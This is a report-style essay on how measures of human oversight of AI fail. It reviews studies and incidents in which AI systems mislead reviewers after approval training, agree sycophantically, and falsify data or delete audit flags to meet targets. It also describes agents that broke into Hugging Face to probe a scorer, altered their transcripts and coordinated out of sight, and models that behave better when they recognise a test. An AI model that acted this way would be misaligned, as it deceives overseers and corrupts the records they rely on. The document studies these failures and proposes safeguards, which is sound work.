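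Even people who have lost something may not know what caused the loss. Half of the patients originally named in the Cigna lawsuit dropped out because they lacked standing. InsuranceNewsNet reports that the judge accepted Cigna's argument that three of them could not claim PxDx had denied their treatment, after the company submitted a sworn statement from one of its doctors. Because a denial letter looks much the same whichever process produced it, some people will wrongly suspect an automated decision, and many who received one will never suspect it.

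Different institutions also leave different kinds of evidence. Privacy International could ask the Home Office for documents because freedom-of-information law applies to government departments. It could not have made the same request to a private insurer, whose internal documents usually become public only through a leak or a lawsuit. A country without freedom-of-information laws, or without journalists who can safely use them, might appear to have no cases.

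Skilful gaming is presumably harder to detect than crude gaming, so the known cases are probably more blatant than the typical one. We also can't use them to estimate how common gaming is, because we don't know what share of cases becomes public. Suppose 5% of the firms in one industry have reduced their human reviews to a formality, and half of these cases become public. In another industry, 50% of firms have done so, but only one case in twenty becomes public. The public would learn about 2.5% of the firms in both industries.

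## Tests and incident reports: AI systems that optimise toward reported figures

An investigator who suspects a human reviewer of rubber-stamping can usually look for records that the reviewer didn't write. That may be impossible with AI systems, because one system can do the work, record it and rate the result. For example, an insurer's AI system could recommend a denial, log how long a doctor looked at it, and score the review for an auditor. Companies already combine some of these roles. Anthropic, for instance, had its own models rate how much of its research Claude leads.

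Most of the tests described below concern answer quality, task scores or business targets, so they apply to measures of human influence only by analogy. Studies of human approval apply more directly, because one such measure, the sign-off rate, counts approvals.

### True quality rises, then falls

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The reward model's score is a proxy for quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when developers optimise heavily for that score. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and defined its scores as true quality. They then trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model and held back another 10,000 for checking.

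Gao and colleagues optimised answers against the proxies in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers from the language model and selects the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model. Reinforcement learning trains the model to write higher-scoring answers. With both methods, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed a simple formula:

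True score = d × (α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The constant α is the initial gain in quality per unit of d, and β determines how quickly that gain erodes. Setting the derivative α − 2βd to zero puts the peak at d = α/2β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, or about 147 answers:

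| Answers to choose from | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Someone who had only seen selection among 100 answers would have no reason to expect the decline. Gao and colleagues predicted it with the formula, which they chose using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed at n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the loss, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

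Unusually, the paper relates its results to Manheim and Garrabrant's four types. If independent, normally distributed noise were the only problem, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, just more slowly, as influence does in the example of the 1,000 firms. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy trained on answers among which the longer ones were better might keep rewarding length in answers far longer than any of those. They expect causal effects to look much like regressional ones in their data. They do not expect to see adversarial effects, because their GPT-3-series models were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies". They warn that the formulas might stop holding for models that are powerful enough.

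Gao and colleagues acknowledge another gap in the design. The experiment used a model's scores as the measure of true quality, so it couldn't detect answers that people approve of but shouldn't.

### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied that gap with real reviewers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the kind of training that Gao and colleagues simulated. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human judgement. Then 35 people reviewed answers and ten students reviewed programs, without knowing whether an output came from before or after the training.

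| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong outputs that reviewers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

After training, the models' outputs were hardly more correct. The models had become better at defending wrong answers, sometimes with invented evidence, and at writing faulty programs that passed the reviewers' tests.

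Such training can lower the override rate even when the AI system makes just as many mistakes. Suppose the system makes 1,000 recommendations a month, of which 400 are wrong both before and after the training. If reviewers accept 41.0% of the wrong ones before and 65.1% after, the number they reject falls from 236 to 140. Leaving aside any correct recommendations they reject, the override rate falls from about 24% to 14%. A regulator could easily conclude that the system had improved, when the reviewers had become worse at seeing its mistakes.

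The reviewers in this example still have influence in one sense, because the system's output would change if they judged differently. But the training has affected how they judge, much as the AI assistant affected the judgement of the residents who held a false belief about a forest.

These results don't establish adversarial Goodhart, because Wen and colleagues call the behaviour unintended and the models need not have known how anyone would use the approvals. If the developer then reads the approval rate as evidence of oversight, the failure is causal, as it is when a company trains an assistant to earn more thumbs-up. The study used models with 7 billion parameters and gave reviewers three minutes per answer or ten per program. More time might have helped the reviewers, although investigators have found that some reviews in practice take much less than three minutes.

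Later work is more mixed. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that optimising chatbots for persuasion with a reward model raised their persuasive effect by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Both effects are small, and across the whole study raters judged 81% of claims accurate. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), rewarding a model only for changing people's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication. But combining clearer guidance, a better starting model and a reward that also depended on the model's methods could improve both its conduct and its persuasiveness.

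*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found no significant effect of preference training on "faking", in which a model appears to comply with a harmful request but deliberately gives a useless answer. It compared only a handful of models, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes from such findings, rightly it seems, that stronger optimisation does not inevitably produce a gap between a proxy and its target, so the gap should be measured in each case.

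### Approval of more and less truthful assistants

Approval and accuracy can diverge without a change in training. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, different written instructions and ran two studies with about 200 people each. People discussed policy questions with an assistant in one study and got feedback on their emails in the other. The baseline assistant had no special instructions, the objective one was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and the strongly sycophantic one was told to put agreement first.

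| Assistant | Agreed with users' stated views in a benchmark | Accurate under repeated challenge | Users' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% | Less respectful and satisfying than the others |
| Baseline | 71.7% | 59.6% | Higher than the objective assistant |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% | Not significantly different from the baseline |

A company that chose among these assistants by user satisfaction would reject the most accurate one and have no clear reason to choose an assistant that is right 60% of the time under pressure over one that is right 9% of the time.

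Participants in the study changed their opinions about equally often with every assistant, and their final emails were of similar quality, so the study doesn't show that the sycophantic assistants reduced people's influence over their own decisions. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more approval to conversations with the potential to disempower them, which is more direct evidence, although it is observational.

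Approval training may also distort the rate at which an AI system changes its answer when a person questions it, a figure that seems to show human control. According to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a model may treat a request to reconsider as evidence that it was wrong, and change its answer even when the person is mistaken. The paper suggests approval training as a plausible cause, but the models' internals could not be examined.

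A reviewer might ask "Are you sure?" about every tenth recommendation without reading any of them. If the system changes its answer half the time, 5% of recommendations will be logged as altered by human challenges. Those changes depend on her asking, but not on any view she holds about the cases. If she instead reads a file and forms a mistaken view, and the system gives way to her, she has real influence, but the result is bad. A regulator who sees only a count of changed answers can't tell which of these happened.

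### Agents with targets to meet

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a file system, so it can change records as well as persuade reviewers. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested what agents do when they can't meet a performance target within the rules. The researchers built 40 simulated workplaces and later revised the study to cover models from 2026.

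In one scenario, an agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and must invite at least 50 eligible people a day. The database contains 55 patients, but only 30 qualify because the other 25 have a test result just above the limit. One model claimed without evidence that these 25 results were data entry errors, and overwrote them with lower numbers. The agent's recruitment report could then have shown that it met the target, and anyone who checked the database would have found matching records.

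Across 12 models, the share of runs with a serious violation ranged from 0.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and most models were at 25% or above. Violations included deleting audit flags, creating dummy files to satisfy a check and inventing data. Claude Opus 4.7's true rate may be above zero, because a model that broke the rules in 8.8% of scenarios like these would have about a 2.5% chance of getting through all 40 without a violation.

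Newer versions were not reliably better:

| Product family | Versions | Violations, older | Violations, newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.5 → 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT | 5.1 → 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 → 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% |
| Grok | 4.1 → 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% |

The rate rose in four of nine such pairs and fell in five. Only the increases for GPT and Grok were clearly larger than sampling error.

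Each scenario came in two wordings, one requiring the agent to achieve the result and the other mentioning only that a good result mattered. Across all the paired runs in the paper, agents broke the rules in 159 of 473 cases (34%) when the result was mandatory and in 139 (29%) when it wasn't, so softer wording helped only a little. The apparent setting mattered far more in one comparison, where agents manipulated data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission but in 4.5% of runs on a nearly identical task for a grant renewal.

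When Li and colleagues later asked the models to judge their own violating runs, seven of the 11 models with violations rated at least 82% of those runs as unethical, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain most of the violations.

The paper describes business and research targets, so its evidence about measures of human influence is only analogous. But an agent with access to an approval log and a required sign-off rate of 95% would face the same choice as the recruiting agent. The deleted audit flags are more directly relevant, because people use flags to find the cases that need their attention. Someone who never sees the flag loses influence over that case, whatever the agent's target was.

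### One model with three scores

METR (2026) had to decide how to count cheating when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

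The estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts. The table's right-hand column applies the same choices to an invented agency with 1,000 AI-assisted decisions. Reviewers there signed 300 after careful reading, approved 500 in bulk and left 200 unsigned.

| Treatment of the suspect cases | Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol (95% confidence interval) | Agency's sign-off rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | 30% |
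| Leave them out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | 60% |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | 80% |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is sensible, but it may understate a model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it properly. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR considered none of the three figures robust, and relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

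A time horizon measures capability, so this too is analogous evidence. It has some relevance to human influence because Chan and colleagues recommend reporting time horizons when judging how far AI could automate research. A regulator who counted successful cheating as ability would greatly overestimate the length of tasks on which AI could replace researchers, and so would think people less necessary than they are. Bulk approvals have the opposite effect of making people look more involved than they are.

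METR believes that the instructions and exact wording of tasks can affect how much the model cheats. It discloses that OpenAI had the right to review its post. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Agents that wanted to understand the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two employees of the AI safety organisation METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated on OpenAI's premises. In August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000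 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

The test asked each agent to break into a program through one specified weakness. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible. Many agents could already produce the code meant to prove success, but expected the automated scorer to reject it because they had not obtained it in the approved way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

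Gao and colleagues had not expected anything like this from their models. The evidence of adversarial Goodhart is unusually good here because the investigators could read the written reasoning in which the agents explicitly discussed the scorer and often recognised that the attack was out of bounds. No comparable record exists of what Cigna's managers were thinking. The written reasoning is strong evidence of motive but not proof, because it may leave out what drives a model's behaviour.

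The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read the transcripts of their actions to check how they had succeeded. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data expressed interest in altering their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified entries. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious trials, but the agents had still begun to corrupt records that only people would later use. An AI system that expects an auditor to read a log of human overrides might tamper with it in the same way, even if no auditor ever reads it.

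The investigation also shows how hard it is to keep an AI system's work separate from the recording and rating of that work. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although about 5% of the agents involved were copies of the same model. Nearly all the others were copies of an unreleased research model. The analysis ran to well over a thousand pages. It contained errors that the investigators missed for some time, and it often reflected the viewpoint of the agent under study. The investigators noticed no lies in it but couldn't rule them out.

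Three people signed the report and checked what they could by hand. They say they still had to defer to the AI analysis to a substantial extent, and that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without it. Their signatures are a sort of indicator of human influence, but readers can judge how much weight to give them only from the report's unusually frank section on limitations.

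### Models that recognise a test

A low rate of misconduct in tests is reassuring only if models behave the same way outside them. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment.

Suppose an agent falsifies records in 30% of real cases where it can't meet its target, but in only 3% of tests that it recognises. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate will be 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 30%, or 8.4%. If a later version recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate will fall to about 4.4%, and a regulator who compared the two versions would see an improvement even though the rate in real cases is still 30%.

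Counts of real incidents have a similar weakness. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how often AI systems try to subvert a company's research, for example by sabotaging experiments or hiding misbehaviour. They treat a rising rate as a sign that the work needs more oversight. But a falling count can mean either fewer attempts or poorer detection. If a company detects 80% of 100 attempts one year and 40% of 160 the next, its count falls from 80 to 64 even though attempts have increased.

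METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct somewhat reassuring because it was overt and OpenAI noticed it, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse. A future model with far fewer visible faults could worry METR more, since it might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI shared already included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR credits OpenAI with not training on the model's written reasoning, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. A company that trained on this reasoning to reduce the number of alarming passages would risk a causal Goodhart failure, in which those passages become rarer but the model's conduct doesn't change.

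### Do contrived tests exaggerate?

Many of these results come from situations that researchers designed to provoke misbehaviour. Li and colleagues deliberately gave their simulated workplaces loopholes and targets that agents couldn't meet honestly. They call the benchmark a stress test and say it can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave in real deployments. Four AI judges scored the runs without human verification, although in 96.5% of runs at least three of them agreed on whether there was a violation. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had unintentionally set impossible tasks, launched tens of thousands of agents at once and switched off some safeguards for the test.

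The objection is a good reason not to read 62.8%, or any other figure here, as a forecast, because an agent that usually has achievable targets will seldom face the choice. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the tendency. Employers also set unreachable targets, the break-in at Hugging Face affected a real company, and a model's ability to recognise tests could cause the figures to understate the tendency.

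Rare falsification can also badly damage an indicator. Suppose AI agents report sign-off rates for 1,000 departments, 50 of which are below the required rate. If the agents falsify the figure for 30% of those 50 and no others, only 15 of the 1,000 reports (1.5%) are false. But all 15 are for departments the regulator wanted to find, so her list of failures shrinks from 50 to 35.

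## Safeguards for each type of failure, and how well they have been tested

The right safeguard depends on the type of failure. If a regulator suspected that AI agents had falsified 15 of those 1,000 reports, she couldn't expose them by collecting more months of data, because the agents could falsify every month's figure. She would need someone to check a sample of decisions without relying on the agents' records. If the 15 departments had instead passed because of a lucky month, more data would have been the cheaper and better remedy. Some safeguards are supported by mathematical arguments or laboratory experiments, while others are proposals that nobody has piloted.

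| Type | Safeguard | Main support | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Shrink extreme scores toward the average; recheck selected cases with a second indicator | Mathematics | The two indicators share errors |
| Extremal | State the range in which the indicator was calibrated; measure again outside it | Mathematics, simulations | Nobody has observed conditions beyond the range |
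| Causal | Try a mandate on a few organisations; use seeded errors to measure what review changes | Laboratory experiments | Seeded errors are easier than real ones, or the question has no agreed answer |
| Adversarial, by firms | Independent sampling with penalties | Investigations | Inspectors miss violations, or firms decide which cases count |
| Adversarial, by states | Evidence that the state does not produce | Reasoning about who controls the evidence | The state blocks access |
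| Adversarial, by AI systems | Measures held back from the system; independent raters | Experiments on AI systems | Developers reuse the measure, or raters share the system's blind spots |

### Correcting for noise

In the example of the 1,000 firms, the top firm scored 96, but its expected influence was only 73. That correction uses the factor k, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in influence, and the regulator doesn't know k. A second indicator can supply it. Suppose she also surveys reviewers at every firm, and the survey's errors are as large as the first indicator's but unrelated to them. True influence is then the only thing that makes the two sets of scores move together, so their covariance equals the variance of influence:

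k = Cov(first indicator, second indicator) / Var(first indicator) = 100 / 200 = 0.5

The regulator can now shrink 96 to 73 although she has never observed influence directly.

She could save money by surveying only the firms that pass. About 39 firms scored at least 75, with an average of 81. Their survey scores would average about 65, give or take about four points. That average would be precise enough to show that much of the first result was noise, but not to identify which firms deserved to pass.

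A recheck is more useful than a formula when a few errors are very large. If faulty software adds 60 points at ten firms, a formula with a single value of k moves every score toward the average by the same proportion, so those firms stay at the top. In the survey, they would score close to the average, which would make the fault easy to see.

Both methods fail if the indicators share errors. Suppose half of the noise variance in each comes from the same inaccurate staff records. The covariance then rises to 150, k appears to be 0.75, and the top firm's corrected score is 84 instead of 73. Its survey score would also be about 84 on average, which would seem to confirm the mistake. Sign-off rates and review times from the same software are likely to share errors. A fresh reading of a sample of files is less likely to share them, as long as somebody outside the firm chooses the sample.

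Firms may also object to the correction. With k at 0.5, a firm that increases its true influence by ten points gets credit for only five. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) includes simplicity, fairness and trust among the things a good metric needs, and a statistical correction that lowers a score by 23 points weakens all three. A regulator might use the corrected scores to decide where to send inspectors, without publishing them as grades.

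### Stating where the calibration ends

An auditor who calibrated her indicator on reviewers with 10 to 30 files a day should publish that range with it. If a department reports 70 files a day, she should treat its influence as unknown and have someone count the outcomes that its reviewers change. Under the earlier formula, 0.2x − 0.002x², the count would be 4.2 per reviewer, whereas her straight line predicts 9.0.

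In the new measurement, reviewers with 30 files a day also change 4.2 outcomes, so the auditor can't use the number of files to tell a department where people read carefully from one where they rush. After recalibrating, she knows she needs a different indicator, such as the time spent on each file.

Manheim recommends setting dates to review a metric, because behaviour changes over time. An annual review may be too slow for AI. Anthropic's index of how much of its research Claude leads rose from less than 1% to 26% in six months, so recalibrating each time the index rises another ten percentage points would make more sense. A review triggered by the indicator's own value can also come too late. In the two-task economy, labour's share was still rising when AI learned the last human task, so only a test of what AI can do would have prompted a review in time.

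Forecasting beyond the observed range sometimes works, as it did in the experiment on reward models. Those researchers could generate 60,000 answers and check their forecast, but nobody can run that kind of check on a whole economy.

Another option, which Manheim suggests, is to use a metric to set a standard instead of maximising it, so that there is less reason to push it to extremes. If a regulator requires careful review of 80% of decisions and gives no credit for more, hospitals have less reason to reach 99.9% with hurried signatures. However, hospitals that were doing better may slip back to 80%. Manheim cites Steven Shorrock's warning that a limit on a measure of efficiency, such as flight crews' duty times, becomes a target.

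### Measuring what review changes

Before requiring a signature on every decision, a regulator could impose the rule on ten randomly chosen agencies and compare them with ten others. In the earlier example, the number of changed decisions per 1,000 could stay at 120, rise to 190, or fall to 60 or zero. If similar agencies typically differ by about 30 changes per 1,000, the regulator could measure the effect to within about 28 either way, which is enough to tell these outcomes apart.

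The results of a trial can still fail to hold under a permanent rule. The agencies in the trial know they are being watched, and a software company that has little reason to build a bulk-approval button for ten customers might build one once the rule covers the whole country. Agencies could also make pointless changes if they expect the regulator to count them, so she needs a measure that is harder to fake.

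Seeded errors are known mistakes placed among real cases to test whether reviewers catch them. In airport security, for example, software adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag and records whether the screener reports it.

Suppose an insurer plants 100 wrong recommendations among a month's claims, and its reviewers reject 60 of them. The reviewers also reject 30 wrong recommendations that were not planted. If planted and real errors are equally hard to spot, those 30 are 60% of the real errors, so there were about 50 and the reviewers missed 20. But if real errors are subtler and reviewers catch only 30% of them, there were 100 and the reviewers missed 70. The estimate is therefore reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. An insurer that wants a good result could plant obvious errors, so someone else should write them.

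Laboratory experiments support seeding errors as a way to measure deference. The simulated flying experiment and the trial with Pakistani physicians both planted wrong advice and found deference that a sign-off rate would have missed. In a workplace, seeding can also change the behavior it measures. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so reviewers who know that someone is planting mistakes may become more alert. The extra alertness is useful, but an employer who seeds errors for only one month a year will be measuring reviewers when they are unusually careful.

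Someone must also remove each planted case before anyone acts on it, which is easy with an invented insurance claim but much harder with a patient on a ward.

Unlike a search for weapons in bags, a loan or planning decision often has no agreed right answer. For these decisions, the regulator can ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI system's. Doing this for a random 5% of cases would limit the extra work. If some of those cases have known answers, she can also tell whether reviewers put any thought into their initial judgements. This method would still miss any influence an AI system had earlier, for example by selecting which cases reached the reviewer or what the file contained.

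Chan and colleagues propose using real errors to compare defects, in what they call an oversight effectiveness retrospective. A company takes a random sample of AI-generated code, analyses and training logs. For each item, it records who or what reviewed the work, what defects appeared, how serious they were and how long it took to find them. Riskier work may get more review, which would distort the comparison, so a company could assign the depth of review at random for low-stakes items.

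Retrospectives are among the most laborious metrics that Chan and colleagues suggest. People may disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis, and defects may surface only years later. A company's existing tests may also be better at catching human errors than AI errors, which would make AI-generated work look safer than it is.

### Comprehension audits

Seeded errors test whether reviewers notice particular mistakes, while the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose test whether people understand the work they approved. Each audit covers one contribution, a piece of AI research that changes what a company makes or believes, such as a completed experiment or a change to how it trains its models. A contribution may include hundreds of runs by AI agents, and whoever directed the work and accepted the results has to answer for all of it.

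The audit resembles a thesis defence. Expert auditors study the contribution, then call a meeting at short notice and question the contributors for perhaps 90 minutes. Contributors may use AI tools to find and display their work but not to analyse it or produce answers. At least one contributor must be able to answer adequately on each important aspect. They need a thorough understanding of the design, the code's behaviour and the research process, and good familiarity with the findings and how they analysed them. They do not have to explain a trained model's behaviour beyond what the field understands.

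The contribution can pass, pass with conditions or fail. If it fails, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on it, including for internal use, until auditors verify that the company has fixed the problem. A unit responsible for repeated failures loses its permission to release anything and must roll back affected releases. Contributors can appeal to a review board, but the pause normally stays in force during the appeal. The company may not discipline individuals for failing, because fear of punishment would give staff more reason to cheat.

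Auditors can examine only a sample. If a share p of contributions would fail, a randomly chosen one passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent audits all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

When p is 25% and n is 17, the chance that every audit passes is 0.75^17, or about 0.0075, so the chance of finding a failure is just over 99%. Bodkin and colleagues give the number of audits required at other failure rates:

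| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

In the formula, p is the share of work that auditors would fail, which may be lower than the share that nobody understands. If half of the teams that lack understanding pass by cramming for the meeting, a true rate of 25% becomes an effective rate of 12.5%, and auditors need 35 audits for a 99% chance of finding a failure. Drawing the sample from too few teams can also lower that chance. If one team in four understands none of its work and all 17 audited contributions come from just four teams, the chance falls to 68%.

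Finding one failure is also much easier than measuring how common failures are. With one failure in 17 audits, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 29% (95% confidence interval). When failures are rare, Bodkin and colleagues suggest that auditors look for warning signs, such as a lack of human review. But only the randomly chosen audits can show whether understanding is improving across the company.

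More audits bring more false alarms. If auditors wrongly fail 2% of contributions that people do understand, a company with no real problem has a 29% chance of at least one failure in 17 audits and an 84% chance in 90. Each failure pauses a release, so the company would have good reason to press for a lenient standard.

Nobody has piloted the audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month trial of 22 audits, which they expect to take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the laboratory's. At that rate, 90 audits in a quarter would occupy about eight full-time auditors. Two auditors would grade each meeting separately, and they should agree at least 90% of the time. The trial would not restrict development, so it couldn't show how a company behaves when a failed audit threatens an important release. If the auditors found no gaps in anyone's knowledge, the trial also couldn't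 show whether the staff understand their work or the test fails to detect ignorance.

People can also understand work without having any influence over it. A team might explain every detail of a training run to an auditor even though its managers would have launched the run whatever the team thought. The proposed pause gives people some power over releases, because work that nobody understands cannot go ahead, but it gives no extra power to someone who understands the work and objects to it.

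### Sampling, penalties and outside evidence

Bodkin and colleagues combine independent sampling with sanctions, which is also the basic defence against a firm that games its figures. The inspector has to choose the cases herself, and the penalty has to outweigh the gain. The manager who cut reviews from 4,000 minutes to 500 saves $3,500 a month at $1 a minute. If an inspector visits in one month out of 20 and recognises sham reviews 90% of the time, the fine must exceed about $78,000 for gaming to lose money on average. A $10,000 fine would average only $450 a month, far less than he saves.

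Ninety per cent may be optimistic, because New York's state auditors found many potential violations of the hiring law that the city's agency had not found.

The inspector must also sample the cases that an organisation has left out. The hypothetical agency that reclassified ten of its AI uses had 80 uses outside the high-impact category, including those ten. If the inspector examined 20 of the 80 at random, she would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the ten. She would still need the authority to overrule the agency's classification.

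Manheim recommends "pre-gaming" a metric, or trying to game it on paper before introducing it. Designers who spent an afternoon asking how a hospital could raise its sign-off rate with little effort would probably think of bulk approval. They should not try to block every trick by prescribing exact methods, because that takes away the discretion people need to do the work well.

States often produce the figures they are judged on, and a regulator can rarely fine them. An international body that ranks governments by how closely they follow public opinion could commission its own surveys before decisions and compare the answers with what governments then do. It could also use court records from other countries, interviews with emigrants and satellite images, which the government doesn't control. Satellite images can show that a ministry has built a data centre, but not whether its officials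 overrule the AI system. A repressive government can also ban surveys or frighten people into giving safe answers, so outside evidence is hardest to get in the countries whose official figures are least reliable.

### Checking AI systems

Developers can hold a measure back by keeping it out of an AI system's training and out of the files the system can read. The experiment on reward models held back the gold score in this way. A held-back measure becomes less reliable if developers keep using it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good versions and releases the one with the highest held-back score. If chance errors have a standard deviation of two points, the winning score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. This is the optimizer's curse again, and the remedy is a fresh measure that nobody used to make the choice.

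Raters should also be independent of the system they rate. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on copies of a model that had taken part in it. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the AI agents' analyses were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Using a rival company's model would remove one conflict of interest, but models trained on similar data may overlook the same things. A regulator could measure how much a rater overlooks by planting falsifications in the transcripts it reviews and counting how many it finds.

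Chan and colleagues apply the same idea to a company's whole system of oversight, and call it oversight red-teaming. Researchers instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments, insert hidden weaknesses in code or manipulate test results. The company then reports the percentage of attempts that its oversight catches, overall and for each type of task. To prevent real damage, the test has to run in an isolated copy of the company's research environment, and building a realistic copy takes a lot of work. Chan and colleagues rate the test's feasibility as low to moderate.

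A good test result may overstate how well oversight works. A company that catches all 20 attempts in a test could still miss up to 14% of such attempts (95% confidence). A model that follows instructions to misbehave may be easier to catch than one that has learned to hide its behaviour. The test also measures what the oversight system can detect, not how staff use it. In a real project, they might ignore the same alarm because a launch is due.

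Bodkin and colleagues point out that this kind of test concentrates on automated oversight and not on what the people involved understand. If one AI system catches another and corrects the damage, the company may be safer, but no person has affected the outcome. To measure human influence, researchers would have to record whether an alarm reached someone who understood it and had the power to stop the work.

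### Evaluators inside AI companies

Most of these checks require access that only the company can grant. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is one of the organisations that would do the embedded work, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing of the attack supports its argument.

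Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. That month more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under its terms, AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them or tie evaluators' pay to their findings. Evaluators should have full editorial control and be free to disclose disagreements.

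Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public. Some other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks, is on the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

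OpenAI followed in November, naming Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will publish its findings, but the main audience for its work is OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

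Critics consider these terms much narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff not on an approved list.

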